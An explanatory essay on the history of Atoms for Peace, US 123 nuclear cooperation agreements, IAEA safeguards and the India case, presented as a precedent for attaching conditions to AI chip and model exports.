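# Atoms for Peace and US nuclear cooperation agreements as precedents for exporting AI with conditions

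## How the United States came to export nuclear technology with conditions

Atoms for Peace was a United States programme that, from the mid-1950s, supplied other countries with reactors, nuclear fuel and training for civil use. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it at the United Nations in December 1953. Each buyer signed a bilateral agreement, promised not to use the supplies for weapons and accepted checks on that promise. These agreements are now called 123 agreements, after section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do most of the checking.

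In *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"*, the nuclear energy analyst Jessica Lovering (2026) counts over 60 power reactors that American firms sold to 17 countries, often as the first in the buyer's civil programme. Lovering describes a trade in which the buyer got superior technology and in return accepted strict security standards and international safeguards. The United States now attaches conditions to exports of AI chips too. It has seventy years of experience, from its nuclear agreements, in selling a technology with civil and military uses while trying to prevent the military ones.

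### Why a civil reactor programme overlaps with a bomb programme

A nuclear bomb needs material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction, in practice either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Producing enough of either is usually the hardest part of building a first bomb, and a civil nuclear industry can work with both.

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so an enrichment plant, today usually a hall of fast-spinning centrifuges, has to raise the share. The same centrifuges can also enrich uranium to the 90 percent usual for weapons. Of 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, the plant must remove about 825 of the other 993. Reaching 20 percent means removing another 140,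 and going from there to 90 percent means removing only about 27 more. The effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of the work of making bomb material is in reaching levels that also have a civil use. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter controls, adds that centrifuges are easier than reactors to hide in small or buried sites.

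Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium within days. Workers behind heavy shielding then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess to make new reactor fuel, so a country can also give a civilian reason for building a reprocessing plant.

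The IAEA measures the risk in significant quantities, its estimate of how much material someone would need to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235). As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. A small five-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year would need five or six years to make 8 kilograms, and a reactor ten times that size would need about six months.

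The American programme exported four main things, and they help the two routes in different ways:

| Export | Help towards a uranium bomb | Help towards a plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Little, unless it comes with HEU fuel | Makes plutonium in its fuel, or in uranium that the operators place near the core |
| Heavy water | None | Lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so the owner needs neither an enrichment plant nor foreign enriched fuel |
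| Fuel | HEU is close to bomb material already; lower-enriched fuel gives an enrichment plant a head start | Contains plutonium after use |
| Training | Uranium chemistry and metalworking | Reactor operation, and the chemistry of highly radioactive material |

Training is harder to control than fuel, because a government can count fuel rods and ask for them back but cannot count or recover what a chemist learned on a course in Illinois.

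### From secrecy to exports

American law at first allowed almost no nuclear trade. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put fissionable material under government control and barred sharing industrial know-how with other countries until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use. None existed, so the sharing did not start. *Public Law 235* (1951) eased the restrictions slightly by letting the government pass certain restricted data to other nations if the President approved. It kept the ban on possessing or transferring fissionable material without permission from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the American nuclear programme.

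By 1953 secrecy had become less useful, because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. On 8 December 1953, in the *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly had ended years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually reach other nations, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" and allot material to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation in countries short of power.

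The proposal was partly a disarmament measure, since material in the bank would no longer be available for bombs. Eisenhower also wanted it to start with small contributions, which he argued would spare governments the suspicions that came with any attempt at complete worldwide inspection. Inspection therefore had only a modest part in the speech that founded the programme, and the system of conditions developed later, along with the exports.

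Congress rewrote the law the following summer, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) took effect as law on 30 August. Roger Jones (1954), who reviewed the bill for the President at the Bureau of the Budget, traced it to Eisenhower's request that February for more cooperation with allies, better rules for sharing nuclear information and a larger role for private firms. According to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, critics had complained that the 1946 Act left too little room for private enterprise and kept technical information from other nations. The new Act let companies own reactors and use fissionable material, although the AEC kept title to the material until 1964. It also set up a programme of international cooperation. Its stated purpose, still in the U.S. Code (2023), is to spread the benefits of peaceful uses as widely as technology and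 "the common defense and security" permit. When he signed the Act, Eisenhower (1954) stressed a domestic benefit in his *Statement by the President*, saying that private business would in time relieve the taxpayer of the enormous cost of commercial nuclear power.

By December 1954, the US government was planning to share nuclear technology without waiting for the international agency. The *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) describes plans to open a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, train foreigners at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and help friendly countries build research reactors, including by supplying enriched material.

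The minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 10 February 1955, which the State Department published as *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), show why the administration was in a hurry. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the United States had held out a great benefit to the world for over a year and would be in serious trouble if it proved "a dud and a bluff". He also dreaded the Soviets getting ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the UN, thought the exhibits and speeches would draw young leaders from around the world to the American side. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson worried about cost, and the President's aide Robert Cutler called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries without the industry to use it. Eisenhower answered with some impatience that people in Paris were paying $62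 a ton for coal, and he pressed for quick negotiations with Turkey, a strong ally that needed electricity.

The people in that discussion were mainly thinking about the Soviet Union and about keeping a promise. Their security worry was that foreign scientists would see advanced American designs. The minutes don't record anyone asking what would happen if a buyer used its reactor to make a bomb. This was only one meeting, though, and preventing diversion was among the aims of the policy the council adopted the next month.

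Eisenhower approved the Turkish agreement, the first of its kind, on 3 May 1955, and it was ready the following month. By early 1957, according to a secret progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957), the United States had negotiated 43 bilateral agreements, and twelve countries had ordered about fifteen research reactors from six American manufacturers. The report lists the programme's objectives: American leadership, faster nuclear development in friendly countries, unity in the "free world", forestalling Soviet success in the same field, access to foreign uranium and prevention of diversion. American companies also had a commercial interest. A dozen were offering research reactors for export, and official policy left sales to private industry where possible. Foreign firms soon began competing to supply larger plants. When an American firm won an Italian power reactor contract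 against British, French and Canadian bids, a 1959 State Department report described the award as especially significant because of the competition.

The early conditions were fairly concrete. Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for use abroad. As highly enriched uranium, that would be 800 significant quantities, each roughly a bomb's worth. Most of what the AEC allocated for export could therefore contain no more than 20 percent uranium-235, with exceptions for some research uses. The AEC leased out research reactor fuel. Used fuel ordinarily had to be reprocessed in American plants or under an acceptable international arrangement, and the AEC offered to buy back plutonium at $12 a gram, or $96,000 for a bomb's worth.

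But the State Department and AEC admitted that no inspections had yet taken place under the bilateral agreements and that nobody had worked out the practical problems. They expected India to try to avoid safeguards. They also noticed that the official objective in their instructions covered only the material America supplied, although the new plutonium that buyers would make with American equipment was an equal or greater problem. Much of the later law deals with this plutonium.

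In the same months, an international conference in New York set up the IAEA, unanimously approving its statute on 26 October 1956 with Soviet support. The agency opened in 1957. *Atoms for Peace Speech*, from Milestone Documents, describes its two tasks as promoting peaceful nuclear power and discouraging the spread of weapons. Eisenhower pledged it 5,000 of the 20,000 kilograms. The planned shared bank was never created because the Soviet Union did not accept the disarmament half of the plan. Most American supply went through bilateral deals, and the IAEA's lasting importance came from its inspections.

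### What a 123 agreement must contain today

Congress tightened the terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which also applied to exports under existing contracts. An agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must now meet nine criteria. The list below paraphrases them from the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

1. **Lasting safeguards on supplied items.** The partner guarantees safeguards on American material and equipment, and on plutonium or enriched uranium that anyone makes with them, for as long as they stay under its control. The duty outlives the agreement itself.

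2. **Safeguards on everything else.** The partner must keep IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, including those that have nothing to do with American supply. Continued supply depends on it.

3. **No explosive or military use.** The partner may not use the exports, or material made with them, for any nuclear explosive device, for research on one, or for any other military purpose. The wording leaves no room for a "peaceful" nuclear explosion.

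4. **A right of return.** The United States may demand back its material and equipment, and any special nuclear material made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

5. **No onward transfer without consent.** The partner may not pass supplied material, reactors or the plutonium from them to a third country or an unauthorised person unless Washington agrees.

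6. **Physical security.** The partner must guard the material adequately, which addresses theft by others more than misuse by the partner itself.

7. **Consent to enrichment and reprocessing.** The partner needs prior American approval to enrich or reprocess supplied material, or any material that it uses in a supplied reactor. Fuel from another country thus comes under American consent once it has been through an American reactor.

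8. **Consent to storage.** Plutonium, HEU and uranium-233, another possible bomb material, may go only into stores that the United States has approved in advance.

9. **The same terms for copies.** If the partner builds a plant with "sensitive nuclear technology" from the United States, meaning chiefly know-how for enrichment, reprocessing or making heavy water, all the other conditions apply to that plant and its products.

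Conditions three, four, seven and nine extend to what the buyer makes with the exports, which closes the gap that officials saw in 1957. This reach is the most distinctive feature of the American terms, because a seller of ordinary machine tools does not usually claim a say over the goods made with them.

The right of return applies only after a test explosion or the formal end of safeguards, so it does not cover a partner that cheats on its safeguards while remaining formally bound by them. The criteria also do not require a partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. An agreement that includes a promise to do so and wider IAEA inspection is known as the "gold standard," which the United States has sought from some countries but not others.

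### How Congress reviews an agreement

The State Department negotiates the text with the Energy Department's consent and consults the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors. The Secretary of State reviews the agreement against the criteria and judges whether the controls are adequate in a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which has a classified annex. The President must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and not unreasonably endanger it.

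Congress reviews an agreement for 90 days of "continuous session", in two parts. The President consults the foreign affairs committees of both houses for the first 30 days. The whole Congress then considers the agreement for 60 days, while the committees hold hearings and recommend approval or rejection. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2024), explains that weekends count, and that the count pauses only during adjournments of more than three days that both houses have approved. If Congress ends its final session before the 90 days are up, the count restarts from zero. Smaller agreements, which cover neither reactors above five megawatts of thermal power nor material for such reactors, need only 30 days before the committees.

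The agreement can enter into force unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. The President, whose administration negotiated the agreement, can veto that resolution, so opponents need a two-thirds vote in each house if the President still supports the agreement. Until 1985, Congress could block an agreement with a concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. Congress changed the rule after the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of this kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

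The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine criteria if applying it would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger defence, but the exempt agreement then takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. An agreement that meets all nine criteria does not need this approval, even if its terms are looser than the gold standard.

Congress can also attach its own conditions when it approves an agreement, and these can delay cooperation for years, as they did with China. Congress approved the 1985 agreement with Beijing but barred export licences until the President certified that China would use the items peacefully. It also suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. President Clinton issued the certification in January 1998, and the agreement could be implemented that March, about twelve years after Congress approved it.

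A 123 agreement sets the terms for nuclear exports but does not itself authorise any. Each export of reactors, major parts or fuel needs its own authorisation, normally a licence from the NRC, which checks many of the same conditions again. Technical help and reactor designs can be exported on lighter terms, under Energy Department authorisations known as Part 810 after the regulations that govern them. These do not require a 123 agreement, though having one in place counts in the applicant's favour.

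Later requests to reprocess need a further approval, called a "subsequent arrangement". For a new reprocessing plant, officials must give the greatest weight to whether the United States would get timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. The United States can consent case by case or far in advance. In 1978, in the first test of the procedure, it approved Japan's request to send used fuel to Britain. In 1988 it gave Japan a 30-year advance consent for such transfers to Europe. Long consents make planning easier for an ally with large reactors, but the United States gives up the chance to reconsider each time.

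Finally, the law requires the President to end exports if a non-weapon state tests a nuclear device, ends its safeguards or seriously violates them, or pursues certain weapons-related work without making enough progress towards stopping. Exports to any country must also end if it seriously breaches its 123 agreement. These triggers are wider than those for the right of return, so a country that cheats on safeguards can lose its future supply even where Washington has no right to demand past supplies back. The President may waive the cutoff on grounds of non-proliferation or defence, and Congress needs another joint resolution to overrule the waiver.

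### Three levels of safeguards, and the treaty bargain

Safeguards are the IAEA's means of checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They are based on bookkeeping, with each country declaring how much material it has and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors then visit the declared sites, take measurements, confirm the layout of the plant and use surveillance equipment to monitor activity between visits. How much they learn depends on which of three kinds of agreement the country has accepted.

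The oldest kind of safeguards covers only supplied items. If the United States sells a reactor, inspectors monitor that reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produces. If the buyer then builds a second reactor next door and supplies its own uranium, inspectors have no right to inspect it. Early American agreements took this approach, and the main safeguards clause in NRC licensing still does, with the wider requirement added separately.

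Comprehensive safeguards cover all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. The second reactor now comes under inspection. Material in a hidden enrichment plant is legally subject to inspection too, but inspectors have routine access only to places the country has declared. A government that doesn't declare a plant has broken its agreement, but the inspectors may have no good way to find out.

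In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq and North Korea had secretly pursued nuclear weapons work despite their commitments. In response, the IAEA completed the Additional Protocol, a model agreement, in 1997. A country that adopts it must report more, including its fuel-cycle research and relevant imports. Inspectors can visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, at short notice. They can also take environmental samples and ask to see undeclared locations when they find inconsistencies. By the Arms Control Association's September 2026 count, 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, have ratified an additional protocol.

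Baker finds no known major failure where comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol were both in force, while the older comprehensive system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the stronger rules work. Few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation under them, and a successful one might not be known. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has an obvious reason not to sign it.

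The duty to accept comprehensive safeguards comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to put their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and members able to help promise to share it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members that supply reactors or fuel to non-weapon states must require safeguards on what they supply.

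Eisenhower's offer became part of a near-universal treaty, the NPT, and civil technology is one of the main benefits members get for giving up nuclear weapons. A weak point of the treaty is that it allows enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards, so a member can lawfully build most of what it would need for a weapon. It can also withdraw on three months' notice. The United States uses the consent rights in 123 agreements to seek more restraint than the treaty requires, but these work only on countries that want something from the United States.

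### The AI items at issue

The AI exports in question are chips, data centres, model weights and access over the internet. The chips are specialised processors, and developers use thousands of them together to train the largest models. US rules grade them partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore scores 16,000. Data centres house the chips and supply their power and cooling, and the resulting processing capacity is called compute. Model weights are the learned numbers in an AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Customers abroad can also use a model or rent chips over the internet, while the hardware and weights stay where they are. Baker concentrates on large-scale training with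 specialised chips because checking looks most feasible there, as inspectors can count chips just as they can count fuel rods. An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, often with conditions on its use or resale. The Commerce Department issues export licences for AI chips and for nuclear-related goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. Some of its rules depend on the item and its destination, such as a chip above a certain TPP going to a certain country. Others, called end-use controls, depend on what the buyer intends to do with the item, wherever it is.

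## India: a research reactor, a bomb test and a fuel cutoff

In May 1974 India became the first country to explode a nuclear device made with help that suppliers had given for peaceful use. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their exports peacefully, and it maintained after the test that it had kept that promise. The United States later changed its terms for selling fuel to a separate Indian project, the Tarapur power station, and the two governments argued for years over whether a seller could add conditions to a deal it had already signed.

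### A reactor, heavy water and two promises

Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a research reactor as foreign aid. Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing it, and India provided the site, the labour and local materials. Canada also trained Indian staff and sent experts for the first period of operation. The reactor, named CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor, US), started up in July 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay.

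CIRUS was a copy of the NRX reactor at Chalk River in Ontario. David Martin's *Exporting Disaster* (1996), written for a Canadian anti-nuclear campaign, notes that Canada had built NRX to make plutonium for the American weapons programme. CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts of heat. A rule of thumb is that a reactor makes one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, which gives about 12 kilograms in a year of 300 operating days, or one and a half significant quantities. Declassified American documents contain the same estimate, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*.

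The United States contributed the heavy water, which let CIRUS run on natural uranium. It agreed to supply the water in 1956 and signed the sales contract on 16 March 1960. The contract, as quoted in a State Department (1970) telegram to the embassy in New Delhi, barred India from reselling the water and allowed it to be used only in India and only for "the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" or research into that use.

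Canada's wording was somewhat stronger. The scholars Abraham and Ramana quote India's undertaking to keep "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" for peaceful purposes, which plainly covered the plutonium. The American sentence restricts the use of the water but doesn't mention plutonium. Neither supplier arranged inspections, and neither promise defined "peaceful".

India also needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. It started work on one at Trombay in 1961 and commissioned it in 1964. Sources disagree about how much the United States contributed. India's government told parliament, in Lok Sabha's *Technology for Reprocessing of Spent Fuel* (2007), that the plant used indigenously developed technology. *Canada’s plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, by the Canadian peace campaigners Artistes pour la Paix, contends that the United States encouraged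 India's reprocessing. Both could be true, since Indian scientists trained in American laboratories under Atoms for Peace and could have used what they learned there to design their own plant.

American intelligence noticed the new plant at once. In May 1964 Thomas Hughes, in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, told the Secretary of State that India was reported to be changing the CIRUS core every six months. Fuel removed from a reactor after a short time yields plutonium better suited to bombs, because longer exposure builds up isotopes that make a weapon harder to design. This was only one report, and operators can have other reasons to change a research reactor's fuel quickly. But ten years before the test, officials in Washington knew that India had a suitable reactor and a separation plant, and that it might be changing fuel on a suspicious schedule.

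### The "peaceful nuclear explosion"

By 1968 Canadian officials were worried that India might be developing a nuclear device. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives.

The State Department disagreed in the 1970 telegram. It argued that nobody can distinguish the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive from that of a weapon, and that any such device can be used to destroy things, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing nuclear weapons. On 16 November 1970 American diplomats gave India a formal note, an aide-memoire, warning that using CIRUS plutonium for explosives of any kind would fall outside the heavy-water contract.

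India rejected that reading, with some justification. The contract did not mention explosives. The warning came ten years after the signing, when the reactor was already running, and one party cannot normally settle a contract's meaning by writing to the other. The United States also had a programme, Project Plowshare, for digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so the idea of a peaceful explosion was not unique to India.

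The Americans were right about the physics, though. Abraham and Ramana agree that setting off a "peaceful" explosive is not inherently different from setting off a weapon, and they see the label as an attempt by Indian leaders to reconcile the explosion with peaceful aims. The difference lies in what the government intends to do next, which inspectors cannot measure, and in this case there were no inspectors.

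Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised work on a nuclear device on 7 September 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. A team of about 75 scientists and engineers under Raja Ramanna built it, using plutonium from CIRUS and an implosion design simpler than the Nagasaki bomb's. They set it off underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on 18 May 1974. *India Nuclear Milestones*, from the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons-related exports, puts the yield at 8 to 12 kilotons.

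The same day, India's foreign secretary telephoned the American deputy chief of mission, David Schneider, to tell him of a peaceful nuclear explosion. In his cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) reviewed the record of promises and warnings and concluded that the United States had "a problem" with the Indian government if the plutonium came from CIRUS. He found "no dissimulation" by Indian officials about their plans, since they had spoken publicly of studying nuclear explosives.

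Schneider's finding shows that this failure differed from secret cheating. India had told its suppliers how it understood the promise, they had objected, and the exports continued to serve the purpose they had objected to. A clause containing the word "explosive", backed by a penalty, would have helped more than better detection. Congress put such a clause and a penalty into American law in 1978.

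The Nixon administration also gave India's nuclear programme a fairly low priority, and intelligence agencies felt no urgency about finding out whether a test was coming, according to William Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. The US embassy in Canada gave some warning in a March 1972 cable, described in *Nixon Era and India Nuclear Program 1972- 74*, a collection of declassified material. The embassy saw no technical or financial obstacle to a test and thought that pressure on India would make one more likely.

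### Who was to blame, and who stopped selling

Canada suspended all nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and asked other governments to do the same. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger preferred a quiet response. He told reporters that the material had come from a Canadian reactor without proper safeguards, not an American one, but he did not mention that the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor.

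Some American officials objected to this silence. In an August memo, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), the agency's director of international security affairs argued for raising the matter with India. He wrote that India had apparently done what the United States had warned it against, and that other countries considering a bomb were watching the reaction. But he also advised waiting until India had given new assurances about Tarapur. Complaining about the breach before then could have led India to withhold them.

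Paul Leventhal, a long-time campaigner against nuclear proliferation, recalls in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that the administration covered up the American role and that Congress was furious when it found out. He traces the 1978 law directly to that anger. By 1980 the State Department accepted that India had "most likely" used some American heavy water, but officials could not be certain because nobody had kept track of it.

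Soon after the test, officials from several agencies had weighed the options in the State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group*. These included doing nothing, seeking firmer guarantees on Tarapur, joining Canada's suspension, withholding economic aid and even helping India with peaceful explosions to gain some influence over the programme. The officials warned that doing nothing would suggest the United States no longer took proliferation seriously. They also reported veiled suggestions from Pakistan of its own test programme, which they thought might take a decade without outside help.

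The officials saw that French and Soviet cooperation would be especially important, because if one seller suspended supply, India could buy from the others. According to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, the French atomic energy commission sent its Indian counterpart a telegram of congratulations while the French foreign ministry began to renegotiate contracts with India.

To address this problem, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where they agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes the group's creation as one of the first American steps after the test. The members at first required safeguards only on what they sold, and did not make comprehensive safeguards a general condition of supply until 1992. So in the first years of the dispute over Tarapur, American law was stricter than the group's rules,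 and a country the United States turned away could lawfully buy from another member.

### Changing the terms for Tarapur

General Electric built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, with American finance. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium the reactors would need over their expected thirty-year life. In return, India agreed to use only American fuel there, to accept IAEA safeguards, to keep the material out of any military use, and not to reprocess or transfer the fuel without American consent. These terms were much stricter than those for CIRUS. After the 1974 test, India also confirmed that it would use American fuel only at the power station, which ruled out using it in any explosive.

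India kept these terms, as far as anyone has shown. But it had built other facilities itself and would not let the IAEA inspect them, and the 1963 agreement did not require it to allow inspections there. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978, made comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports after a grace period of roughly two years. Congress applied the condition to each export licence, so it took effect even where an existing agreement promised the fuel.

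A State Department legal memorandum in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the record of two days of hearings, explains how Congress reached this compromise. Supporters of a strict rule expected it to push more countries to accept comprehensive safeguards. The Carter administration worried about countries that had built reactors relying on American fuel, and expected them to look for other suppliers or make their own fuel. The two sides settled on a grace period and a presidential waiver.

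Their compromise left an ambiguity. The condition applied to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and also to earlier ones if the first export "would occur" after 10 March 1980. India's suppliers met the first deadline with two applications, filed in September 1978 and August 1979, for a total of about 38 tons of low-enriched uranium. But the American government took so long to decide that the fuel was still in the United States when the second deadline passed.

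The NRC concluded on 16 May 1980 that any export after 10 March needed comprehensive safeguards, and that it could not issue the licences. The State Department's lawyers thought the phrase "would occur" in the law referred to what the applicant had reasonably planned. They believed the law was meant to stop companies from stockpiling licences before the deadline, and saw little sense in punishing a buyer for the US government's delays.

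Carter agreed with his lawyers, but he did not have to persuade the NRC. The law let him authorise an export that it had turned down if withholding the export would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger American security. He did so on 19 June. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) wrote that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement. India could then consider itself free to reprocess the American fuel it already had. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

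### The fight in Congress

Both sides' strongest argument concerned the fuel India already had. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that the used fuel at Tarapur contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. That was at least 125 significant quantities, although plutonium from power reactors is less convenient for bombs than what CIRUS produced. Rowen called it "a kind of hostage". India maintained that it could do what it liked with the material if the deliveries stopped. Rowen thought India was blackmailing the United States and that giving in would not help for long, because the agreement would expire in 1993 and, in his view, leave the United States with no further rights over the plutonium.

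The State Department drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If the United States stopped supplying fuel, India might reprocess the used fuel or take Tarapur out of IAEA safeguards, which no country had done with a safeguarded plant. The United States would also lose its veto over the use of the material and its right to buy surplus plutonium. India would still get fuel, because the Soviet Union had already offered to supply it.

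Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had worked on the 1978 law, answered that the United States had already made two concessions. It had not protested about the heavy water, and it had sent Tarapur another load of fuel in March 1979. Neither had produced progress on safeguards. John Glenn, who chaired the first day of the hearings, thought it would be extremely difficult to refuse any other country after approving this shipment. When the administration's witnesses insisted that the case was unique, Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that they could give the same reasons the next year and the year after that.

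Church had found a weakness, because the arguments for keeping India's goodwill did not depend on the grace period, and Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher would not rule out more shipments after it ended. But the critics never had a good answer to what would happen to the plutonium.

Both foreign affairs committees voted against the shipment that September. The full House also voted against it on 18 September, by 298 to 98, but blocking it required a majority in both chambers. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. On 24 September the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow the shipment.

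The White House hoped the decision would help bring all of India's nuclear facilities under safeguards. The Indian government thanked Carter but ruled that out almost immediately. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* reported that Mrs Gandhi's government still regarded comprehensive safeguards as discriminatory, because the major nuclear powers did not accept them for themselves.

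The reprieve lasted about two years. American deliveries had ended by 1982, and France agreed to supply the enriched uranium instead. China and Russia later sold India fuel for Tarapur too.

### What the cutoff achieved

The cutoff failed in its main aim because India never accepted comprehensive safeguards. The administration had been right in 1977 that if one seller imposed a rule, the buyer would go to another. But the worst of its predictions did not come true. India kept Tarapur under inspection after the American fuel stopped, perhaps because new suppliers also wanted safeguards. French supply therefore helped preserve the American safeguards even though it weakened the sanction.

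Withholding this fuel seems unlikely to have slowed the weapons programme. Tarapur needed enriched uranium to make electricity for western India, but CIRUS ran on natural uranium and did not need the American deliveries. The United States was therefore threatening the region's electricity supply to influence work at separate facilities. In 1977 India began work at Trombay on Dhruva, a larger reactor of the same general type as CIRUS, with a capacity of 100 megawatts. By the same rule of thumb as before, Dhruva could make about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, nearly four significant quantities.

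Heavy water would have been a better target for a cutoff than fuel. India was badly short of it after 1974, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union promised 200 tonnes in 1976 and 1977, but India got only the first 50 without safeguards and had to accept monitoring for the rest. A 1976 American cable held by the Ford Library shows that the safeguards also covered the material India would produce with the water, a condition not stated in the 1960 American contract.

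India found ways around this shortage, some of them illegal. According to the Wisconsin Project's chronology, between 1982 and 1987 India smuggled in heavy water from the Soviet Union, China and Norway through a German broker, and used it to make plutonium for weapons. In 1986 Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project compared India's known supplies with what its reactors needed, and inferred that the gap was too large to explain without diversion or secret imports. By then India was running three new reactors without inspection. The controls had made heavy water scarce enough to be worth smuggling, but they did not stop the weapons programme, and India tested again in 1998.

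The clearest effect was on electricity. *Nuclear Power in India*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, estimates that India was largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years, and that this held back its civil programme until 2009. Canada and later the entire suppliers' group also took part in the embargo, so the American decision on Tarapur caused only some of the damage.

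India's policy of technological self-reliance is older than the embargoes, although its government now presents them, with some justification, as the reason for it. The Trombay separation plant was running ten years before the test. IAEA's *India's Atomic Energy Programme*, an article from about 1979, describes India as the only developing country with the complete fuel cycle, from uranium mining to reprocessing, after almost three decades of effort. By the time the United States threatened to stop selling to India, the country could already do most of the work itself.

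The cutoff may have influenced other countries more than it influenced India. After 1974 any government thinking of following India's example could expect to lose foreign fuel and equipment, and the United States and Canada pressed allies such as Italy and Japan harder to ratify the NPT. This deterrent effect is hard to see from India's case alone.

### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would resume civil nuclear cooperation. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, finished or under construction, on the civil list. India could keep its weapons, and the IAEA would have no access to its military facilities.

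That still fell far short of comprehensive safeguards, so India needed exceptions from both American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Congress passed a special law in 2006, and in September 2008 the group, at the Bush administration's urging, exempted India from some of its export guidelines. Bush signed the law approving the agreement on 8 October, and the agreement entered into force on 6 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In July 2010 the two governments agreed on arrangements for reprocessing American-origin fuel in two new Indian plants, which India has yet to build. Thirty years earlier, Carter had continued to supply such fuel partly to prevent India from reprocessing it.

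Defenders of the agreement argued that the embargo had failed. India had its bombs and would not give them up, so they thought it better to have 14 reactors under inspection than to hold out for all of them. They also pointed to India's need for electricity and its record of not selling sensitive technology to others, which the State Department had praised in 1980. Many also wanted a stronger partner against China. A critical essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that one of the deal's architects thought India's problem was having too few nuclear weapons.

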